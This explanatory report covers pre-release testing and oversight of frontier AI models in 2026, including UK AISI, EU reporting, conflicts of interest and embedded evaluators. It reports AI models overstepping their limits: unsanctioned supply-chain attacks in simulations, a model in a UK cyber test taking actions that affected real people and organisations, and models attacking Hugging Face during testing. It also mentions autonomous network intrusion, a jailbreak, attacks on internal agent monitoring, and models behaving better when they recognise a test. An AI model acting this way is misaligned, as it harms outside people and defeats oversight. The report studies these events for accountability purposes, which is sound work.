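The White House had changed its position by 11 October, according to *The Telegraph*. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) summarised the report as saying that developers could again give UK AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration. Butcher adds that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied privately for the change, and that it also covered Google DeepMind's models.

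The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters, and both of these articles rely on *The Telegraph*. The institute's next test provides better evidence. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute tested a pre-release version of the model from 10 to 13 November, so it must have had access at least a week before OpenAI released the model on 17 November. It is not publicly known whether American agencies had finished with the model by then.

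UK AISI had received the earlier GPT-6 Astra by the start of September, since OpenAI's system card of 3 September covers two of the institute's evaluations of the model. The runs in which GPT-6 Astra attacked a simulated network may have come later, since the institute published them only on 1 December, with those of GPT-6.2 Astra.

None of this shows that Anthropic has resumed sharing its models. The institute says in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) that it expects to test other developers' models. It does not appear to have published any test of Mythos 5.1.

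### The Zero Energy test

The institute calls its hardest simulated company network Zero Energy. Institute staff spent five months designing, building and securing it with SpecterOps, a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier networks of this kind contained a weak path for the model to find. The builders of Zero Energy followed many of the usual recommendations for defending a real network and left no deliberate way in, so a model had to find a weakness they had missed.

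The institute gave three OpenAI models the task of breaking in without human help, and switched off their cyber safeguards:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | None | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time to succeed | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost of running the model | – | $429 | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier networks. De Zoete wrote that his staff had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

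Twelve successes in twelve runs do not prove that the model always succeeds. If the runs were independent, a model that failed 22% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve. But the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be due to chance.

The conditions favoured the attacker. No security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9 explains in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). In a real company, somebody might notice an intruder during the 15 hours of a typical run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so if it had the same head start, the mistake cannot fully explain Astra's success.

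The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models Critical for cyber capability. This check is useful because the rating determines how strong OpenAI's safeguards must be, and the company otherwise grades itself. But OpenAI had only four days between the last British run and the launch, so it would have had little time to react to a surprising result.

### What a second government adds

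UK AISI's other work on GPT-6 Astra better illustrates why different methods matter. In the test OpenAI built after the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol often attacked the forbidden target and Astra never did, so Astra looked better behaved.

The British testers instead looked for similar behaviour with Petri, a tool that uses language models to simulate the outside world, so every action the tested model took was simulated. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that Astra attacked forbidden targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software or people that the target depends on.

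The two tests therefore ranked Astra and Sol in opposite orders. Both results may be correct, because OpenAI planted two particular targets in a real test system, while the institute simulated a wider range of situations. A reviewer who saw only OpenAI's result might have concluded that the company had solved the problem. Two governments that design their tests separately could also get usefully different results.

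One objection is that a model may behave badly in a simulation only because it has guessed that nobody can get hurt. Researchers at UK AISI examined this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). They found that Mythos 5 often decided that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for this. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models and advised testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to suspect a simulation.

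More testers also find more flaws. If two teams search independently and each finds 60% of a model's serious weaknesses (an invented figure), together they find 84% (1 − 0.4²). If they use the same methods, they will mostly find the same weaknesses, and the second team will add little. British testers therefore contribute most when they don't copy the American tests.

A second government can also check the first one's conclusions. If American officials called a model too dangerous to release, or safe when it was not, the developer and the public could compare that judgement with British results. This matters more when the first government publishes little. The American benchmark for cyber capabilities is classified, and CAISI has published no results for either Astra model, while anyone who reads the British findings can criticise them.

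### What it costs

UK AISI itself had an accident while testing Mythos 5 in July 2026. Its staff gave the model a hacking exercise with the cyber safeguards off and internet access deliberately switched on, which was then normal for its cyber tests. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published a report on 4 August and no longer allows internet access as standard in these tests.

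Every extra laboratory that runs an unprotected model is another place where a model can attack outside systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all had this happen during tests, so the danger is not specific to Britain. The White House official did not mention the incident in the reasons Politico reported, although it would have been a more specific objection than the developers' nationality.

More people would also hold the developers' secrets. The American Trade Secrets Act does not bind British staff, so a company has to rely on British law and its own agreement with the institute. The risk of theft depends on how testers access the model. If they use it through the developer's servers, the institute never holds the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), so thieves who broke in could steal test results and design documents but not the model itself. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's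 former chief scientist, told *The Guardian* that AI companies' own security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models.

The time lost depends mostly on whether the two governments test one after the other. In the invented calendar for a launch in early 2027, American agencies get the model on 1 February, trusted partners on 3 March and the public on 31 March. If Britain had to wait for a full American review, its testers would start on 3 March and have four weeks before general release. But the trusted partners would already be using the model, so the testers would find any serious flaw too late to protect them. If both governments started on 1 February, Britain could finish before the trusted partners received the model, as long as the developer had enough engineers to support both teams.

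A short delay might still leave Britain time to test a model. The institute ran GPT-6.2 Astra against Zero Energy in four days. But a few days were not enough for Fable 5, and the institute was still attacking its safeguards when Anthropic launched the model. American officials could meet their stated aim by testing first for a fixed period, say ten days, and then letting Britain start while they continued. No published account of the September request mentions a time limit.

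### Reports to the European Union

The European Union has more legal power than Britain but asks for less access. Its AI Act sets duties for companies that put general-purpose AI models on the European market. The duties took effect in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a class that by default includes any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

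A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission can therefore receive the notice months before a launch, but learns little more from it than that the model exists. The developer must also test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

The details are in a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, while Meta refused. Signatories write a "model report" for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must contain:

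- a description of the model, how the company trained it and how it expects people to use it;
- the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable;
- the results of its risk assessments, with sample inputs and outputs from its tests;
- its safeguards and its security measures;
- any available reports from independent testers, or an explanation of why there were none.

The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office accepts that a company is acting in good faith, the company may send an interim version at launch and the full report up to 15 working days later. The interim version must still explain why the company decided to go ahead. The company doesn't need approval or have to wait after reporting, so it can deliver the report and launch the same day.

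The AI Office therefore gets a document, usually at launch, while UK AISI gets a working model beforehand. The Commission can demand access to a model, including its source code, if a company's documents are not enough to judge compliance or if officials are investigating a systemic risk. It can also restrict or withdraw a model and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But these investigation and enforcement powers do not create a routine test before each launch.

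| | UK AISI | American review under the June order | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | No | No | Yes, for models on the EU market |
| What reviewers normally receive | The model, often without safeguards | The model | A written report |
| When | Whenever the developer agrees | Up to 30 days before trusted partners | By launch, or up to 15 working days later with an interim report |
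| Can reviewers demand the model? | No | Not under the order | Yes, under set conditions |

A request like ONCD's would have had less effect on the European system. A company that owes the AI Office a report cannot refuse to send it because an American official would prefer to test the model first. The code does let signatories remove passages if national security laws that apply to them require it, so a report could omit classified American test results, but an informal request does not meet that condition.

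However, the Act would have helped little with Mythos 5.1 in September, because its duties depend on a model reaching the European market and Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. Anthropic would have had to submit a report on Fable 5.1, which Europeans could use. That report might have contained much of the same information if the two models differ mainly in their safeguards, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did. But European officials could not count on a report about Mythos 5.1 itself until Anthropic offered it to customers in Europe.

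## Conflicts of interest among developers, reviewers and agencies

A conflict of interest exists when a person or agency judging a model also stands to gain or lose from the result. It gives outsiders a reason to doubt the verdict, though it does not prove that anyone judged dishonestly. Such doubts are hard to settle in pre-release testing because much of the evidence is secret.

### People who change sides

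In April 2026 the Department of Commerce picked Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI. He started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), Slashdot's summary of a *Washington Post* report. The *Post*'s sources said officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which was in a bitter fight with the administration. MeriTalk noted that his LinkedIn profile listed him on the company's technical staff from December 2024. In the Commerce Department's milder account, reported by Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, the department selected somebody else while Burns was still being onboarded, and an official thanked him for his willingness to serve.

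Elizabeth Kelly was the first director of the American institute, which signed its agreement with Anthropic in August 2024. She stepped down shortly after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and later joined Anthropic as head of "beneficial deployments", according to Fortune (2026).

American ethics law seldom forbids people to move between AI developers and government, but it limits what they may work on. The main rule for serving officials, 18 U.S.C. § 208, makes it a crime to take part "personally and substantially" in a matter that affects their own finances, those of a spouse or minor child, or those of a company with which they are negotiating a job. A government tester who owned part of Anthropic therefore could not evaluate Claude. An exemption covers up to $15,000 of publicly traded shares, but not shares in a private company. Under a separate regulation, officials should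 stay out of matters involving an employer they left less than a year ago if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality, unless their agency authorises them to take part.

Under these rules, Burns could have led CAISI and left Anthropic's models to a deputy for some months. But CAISI had by then announced testing agreements with only two developers, including Anthropic, so a director who could not deal with Anthropic would have been of limited use.

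Agencies can also waive the rule on shares. The weakness of a waiver is that the official's own employer decides whether the investments matter. In 2025 the White House gave David Sacks, its AI adviser and a venture capitalist, waivers to work on technology policy while keeping some investments. *The New York Times* reported that November that he still had stakes in hundreds of companies with ties to AI. His spokeswoman said he had complied with the rules. Sacks did not test models, but he influenced the June 2026 order, and Axios credited him with keeping a licensing regime out of it.

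18 U.S.C. § 207 restricts former government employees' contact with their old colleagues. They may never represent a company before the government on a specific matter they personally worked on. For matters that were only under their responsibility, the ban lasts two years. Senior officials also may not lobby their old agency on any matter for one year. But former employees may still take a job with a company and advise it privately, and most of the limits expire within two years. Chris Liddell, a deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term, joined Anthropic's board in February 2026, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* (2026) reported. He had left government five years earlier.

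Indirect ties are harder to regulate. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes a White House adviser and staff with links to a non-profit funded by a major Anthropic investor. Some critics called this a conflict of interest. Section 208 would not usually cover such links, because having worked for the non-profit does not give a person a financial stake in the company.

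British civil servants must declare any shareholdings they could use their position to profit from, and must stay out of decisions that could affect the value of their investments. For up to two years after leaving, they may need permission to take a job related to their old one. Ministers face similar rules. Rishi Sunak, whose government set up the British institute in 2023, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. The committee that vetted such appointments told him not to lobby the government for either company until two years after he had left office, and he promised to give his pay to charity. The committee could not punish anyone who ignored its advice. The government closed it that month and divided its work between two other bodies.

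Stricter rules would deprive both institutes of expertise. Geoffrey Irving had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became UK AISI's chief scientist. After Burns, Commerce appointed Chris Fall, who had managed science programmes at the Department of Energy and MITRE and had not worked for a developer. Fall resigned within three months, and the director of NIST took over as acting head, MeriTalk reported.

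### Borrowed computers, tools and explanations

A reviewer who needs a developer's engineers, computers and documents has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, and may see only what the company thought to provide. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, described this dependence in 2025 when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the company's models. Anthropic gave METR non-public evidence through existing internal documents, written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees. METR could compare these with each other and with its own tests of Claude, but had no independent source inside the company.

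Government testers may come to depend on developers in the same way. In June 2026 Anthropic promised them staff, tests, tools and a "significant compute allocation". A large test can require thousands of runs of an expensive model, so the company that supplies the computing power influences how thorough the test can be.

A similar conflict can arise when an agency tests one developer's model with software built by a competitor. UK AISI used Petri, a tool built by Anthropic, when it found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked forbidden targets in simulations. Nothing suggests that Anthropic designed Petri to embarrass a competitor, and OpenAI can inspect the tool for bias because it is open source.

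Reviewers usually guard against conflicts of interest by raising money from sources other than developers. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, about seven times CAISI's regular annual allocation. Such funding lets a reviewer hire good staff and turn down payment from developers. But only the developer can provide access to an unreleased model, so even a well-funded reviewer still needs the developer's consent.

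### The Pentagon as customer and judge

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. The two sides later disagreed over its terms. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic insisted on its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. When talks failed at the end of February 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, moved to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, the term means a risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a system used for national security. Anthropic objected that the government had never publicly applied the label to an American company.

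The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, had access to Anthropic's Mythos models even though the Pentagon had blacklisted the company. Parts of the agency did not lose that access until June. That month, Axios pointed out that the Pentagon treated Anthropic as too dangerous for the government's own use, while the Department of Commerce treated its models as too dangerous for foreigners.

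An agency that both buys and judges models could be biased in either direction. Staff who want to use a model may play down its dangers or ask for early access that a test doesn't require. They may also be harsher than the evidence warrants if they are in a dispute with the supplier. The NSA director, who designates covered models under the June order, works within the department that quarrelled with Anthropic, though there is no public evidence that the dispute changed any test result. A developer negotiating a contract could also hesitate to tell testers about a weakness that might lower the price.

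One safeguard is to separate testing from purchasing. CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, not the Pentagon, and continued testing Anthropic's models. But it has also agreed to help the government's civilian purchasing agency evaluate AI, so the separation is incomplete.

Before excluding a supplier under the law on supply-chain risks, the Pentagon must find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and it must notify Congress. But the Pentagon made this decision about Anthropic while the two were in dispute, and the statute lets it shield some decisions from court review. Anthropic still sued. In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation. Such litigation can take much longer than a product launch, so a developer with a model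 ready for release may prefer to settle with the Pentagon even if it expects to win.

### What Amazon stood to gain and lose

Amazon's researchers found a way past the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, and Amazon's chief executive told the treasury secretary. Amazon had a financial interest in Anthropic and also competed with it. It had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and it sells access to Claude through its cloud service alongside its own Nova models.

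Amazon lost money as an investor and distributor when Fable 5 went offline, but it may have gained customers as a competitor. It also had a legitimate reason to raise the alarm, because it runs computer systems that criminals might attack with a model that is good at hacking. These interests conflict, so we cannot infer from them why Amazon spoke up.

Officials and the public still needed to know about Amazon's conflicts of interest. The official who explained the export controls to Axios said only that "another company" had claimed a jailbreak. Anthropic named Amazon in its account of 30 June but did not mention that Amazon was an investor. A short declaration of shares, sales and competing products would take an informant very little effort and would help officials judge how far to rely on its report.

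The better safeguard is for someone neutral to repeat the test. The informant's motives don't affect whether a jailbreak works, but the informant can overstate the result's importance by leaving out that other models do the same thing. Anthropic made that comparison with eight other models, but only after the government had acted, and Anthropic had an even stronger interest in the answer than Amazon did. CAISI tested the safeguards but published no report.

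Anthropic has since opened a reporting programme on HackerOne, a website where companies receive and reward reports of security flaws, and promised that a team will monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. This gives competitors and independent researchers a quick way to report a jailbreak. But the company judges the severity of each report itself, so someone who distrusts its judgement will still go to the government.

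### Developers who help to write the standard

Developers know more than anyone else about how their models fail, so a standard that officials wrote without them would probably be bad. But involving developers risks regulatory capture, in which an industry gains so much influence over its rules that they serve the industry instead of the public. Capture can also favour large companies over small ones, which was Sacks's objection to licensing.

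One example of a conflict of interest is the severity scale for jailbreaks that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Those three companies have invested in Anthropic or committed money to it, and they sell its models through their cloud services. They also compete with Anthropic, so they have some reason to resist a scale that suits it alone. But none of them would benefit from a scale that often forced developers to withdraw models.

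At least one choice in the draft happens to suit developers. A jailbreak scores low on capability gain, one of the four criteria, if widely available tools can already do what it enables. This is a sensible rule for deciding which flaws to repair first, but it also means the same jailbreak can count as less serious once a developer's competitors release more capable models. A representative of hospitals or electricity companies might have asked for a measure of total harm as well.

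A White House budget office circular addresses such conflicts by directing US agencies to favour voluntary standards from bodies that are open to all interested parties, balance competing interests, follow fair procedures and hear appeals. The severity scale is at too early a stage to have passed through such a body, though Anthropic has invited other companies and model providers to join. The June order's testing framework was less open, because officials took comments from three large developers and then kept the final text secret. Fair procedures also do not guarantee balance, since consumer groups often cannot afford to send experts to every meeting, as large companies can.

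### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let a manufacturer's employees make official findings, which goes further than any AI arrangement has. The FAA has long lacked the staff to inspect every part of a new aircraft, so it authorised Boeing to run a unit whose members were paid by Boeing but represented the FAA when they checked whether designs met the safety rules.

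Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after faulty sensor readings activated software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. In its final report on the aircraft, published in September 2020, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. At least four of Boeing's authorised representatives knew about this, and none told the FAA.

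The committee also obtained a survey that Boeing conducted in 2016, during the MAX's certification. Of the representatives who responded, 39% perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. The true shares may have been higher, because Boeing was surveying its own staff, who had reason to be careful about what they admitted.

In December 2020, Congress changed how the FAA delegates certification work to aircraft manufacturers by passing the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA now has to approve each member of a manufacturer's unit that does this work and appoint its own safety advisers to work with the members. Managers who interfere with a member's official work face civil penalties. The FAA must also examine a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating certain decisions about critical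 systems.

In February 2024, an expert panel created by the act reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit to give managers fewer chances to interfere, but that managers could still retaliate, notably through pay and decisions about whom to lay off first. The reform reduced the pressure on the people who checked Boeing's work but did not remove its source, which was that Boeing still employed them.

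Anthropic's engineers who sit beside government evaluators do not have the power that Boeing's representatives had, because the engineers explain the system and officials write the findings. The engineers could still repeat the failure of 2012 by not mentioning an alarming internal test that the evaluators don't know to ask about.

### Examiners inside banks

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, instead wrote in September 2026 that placing outside evaluators inside AI companies had a parallel in banking, and the company repeated the comparison in October. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, assign teams to the largest American banks year-round. Some of these examiners have worked in the banks' offices. The teams read internal records, question staff and follow problems over months.

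Unlike METR, bank examiners have legal authority. A bank cannot refuse an examination or choose its examiners, and the regulator can order changes and impose fines. The OCC gets most of its funding from fees paid by the institutions it supervises, but a bank that dislikes a finding can't withhold its fee. The examiners' reports stay confidential, so the public learns less from them than from METR.

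There is reasonable evidence that close supervision works. The economists Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser (2020) compared banks of similar size that received different amounts of attention from the Federal Reserve because they ranked differently within their districts. The banks that received more attention held safer loans but did not grow more slowly or earn lower profits.

But closeness to a bank can make examiners timid. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia, to study its failures before the financial crisis. Staff told him that colleagues stationed at banks deferred to the bankers. One said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Regulators try to prevent this by moving lead examiners to another bank after a few years. Federal law also requires senior examiners to wait a year after leaving the agency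 before taking a job with a bank they supervised.

An examiner who finds a problem may still not get it fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that the supervisors had not acted forcefully enough on what they knew.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, desks and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk assessment teams have, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in categories agreed in advance, and Anthropic decides which passages fall into them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists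 the company's expectations of evaluators, including that they hold no equity in the developer they evaluate. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

METR's main investigation ran for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data. METR accepted no payment but did use free tokens, the units companies use to measure model usage. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as three.

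Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove secrets that could help competitors. METR had the right to tell readers about the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

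METR criticised its host despite the arrangement. On the same day, it published *METR's Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had been blunter in May, when it did not think an earlier Anthropic report adequately supported its conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a small survey of how staff used its models.

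SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff and only as much authority as Anthropic chooses to leave it. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges points out that the accounting profession would generally consider accountants to have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they audit. METR's published criticism is good evidence that these ties have not silenced it, but weaker evidence that they have no effect, because readers cannot see any criticism that a more distant reviewer would have added.

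Accenture, a second evaluator, has a more obvious financial interest. The consulting firm helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it profits when they trust the technology. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

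### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI announced narrower agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of the promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

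*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the non-profit research laboratory Transluce, gives detailed terms for a six-week pilot, beginning in early December, to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI supplies the computing power and devices. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on requests for further access. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

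That last restriction matters because one purpose of working inside a company is to see models that outsiders cannot. Transluce can take its complete findings and any disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers but is still part of OpenAI's structure.

Apollo Research, which is to place six staff at OpenAI for four months, has different terms. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes them. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. If Apollo has no other evidence, OpenAI can therefore keep an employee's warning out of the report by declining to confirm it, although Apollo may tell readers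 that OpenAI declined.

OpenAI's rules for all four groups cover disclosure of conflicts, cooling-off periods and the timing of publication, and OpenAI can ask for delays. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is an example of why disclosure is needed. It is due to help OpenAI monitor and debug its training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An assessor that might one day sell itself to OpenAI has a reason to please it, even after refusing once.

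| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Examiners at a large bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewers? | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Transluce and approves its staff | The regulator |
| Who pays them? | METR | Transluce | The regulator, often from compulsory fees |
| Can the company block findings? | No | Yes, on internal-only models | No |
| Can it redact? | Yes, within agreed categories | It can request redactions of non-public information | No, but reports are confidential |
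| Can anyone order a repair? | No | No | Yes, the regulator |

Apollo's right to describe these limits has already proved useful. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that by 4 December Apollo had told the public that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models would act against users. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had called the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

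### How close should a reviewer be?

The best argument for reviewers working closely with developers is that some dangers never appear in the finished product. In July 2026 OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during internal testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Reviewers who see only the final version also learn little about the company's monitoring, and a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

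METR reported that two short stays inside AI companies uncovered new vulnerabilities. In one, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring of its AI agents. In the other, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, did the same at OpenAI. Working on site saves time, because a company engineer can explain a strange result before the testers waste a day on it. Companies are also more willing to share secrets with people they know, although critics worry about this kind of trust.

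In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) doubts that access alone can settle much, arguing that there are no agreed methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Unlike an accountant checking a company's books against established rules, an AI evaluator has to make a judgement that other experts might dispute. If the evidence stays private, those experts cannot correct mistakes and the field cannot develop standards. METR's estimate has this problem, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that other researchers would need to reach their own figure.

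The strongest evidence for any safeguard comes from pollution control in India. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran a two-year experiment with nearly 500 factories in Gujarat. Normally each factory chose and paid its own environmental auditor. For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less. Reviewers hired by AI developers have a similar incentive to please their clients, although judging an AI model is harder than measuring smoke.

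None of the evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI has all these protections. METR and Transluce refuse payment from the developers, but the developers chose them and can decline to invite them back. Government reviewers have more of the protections, since taxpayers pay them and companies do not select the individual testers. A company can still refuse to give them a model, as happened to Britain with Mythos 5.1.

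Evidence from AI testing supports repeating measurements. UK AISI's simulations and OpenAI's own test ranked GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in opposite orders, a disagreement that neither would have revealed alone. METR and Apollo have shown that the right to disclose redactions also works in a limited way, because readers learn that evidence is missing but still can't see it.

The evidence for restrictions on changing jobs is more mixed. The economists David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) traced the careers of American bank regulators and found that more of them left for the private sector when enforcement was strict. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that regulators go easy on banks in the hope of a job, and fits better with banks hiring people who understand demanding rules. A ban on hiring from developers would therefore deprive agencies of expertise, with no clear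 evidence of a benefit. Rules against owning shares do much less harm, because testers can sell their shares and still use what they know.

Developers could be required to pay a fee into a fund, which a public body would use to pay evaluators it assigned. This would combine the OCC's financing with the method that worked in Gujarat. It would require a law and a public body that doesn't buy the models. Anthropic has set 15 December 2026 as the target date for its own proposal on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.
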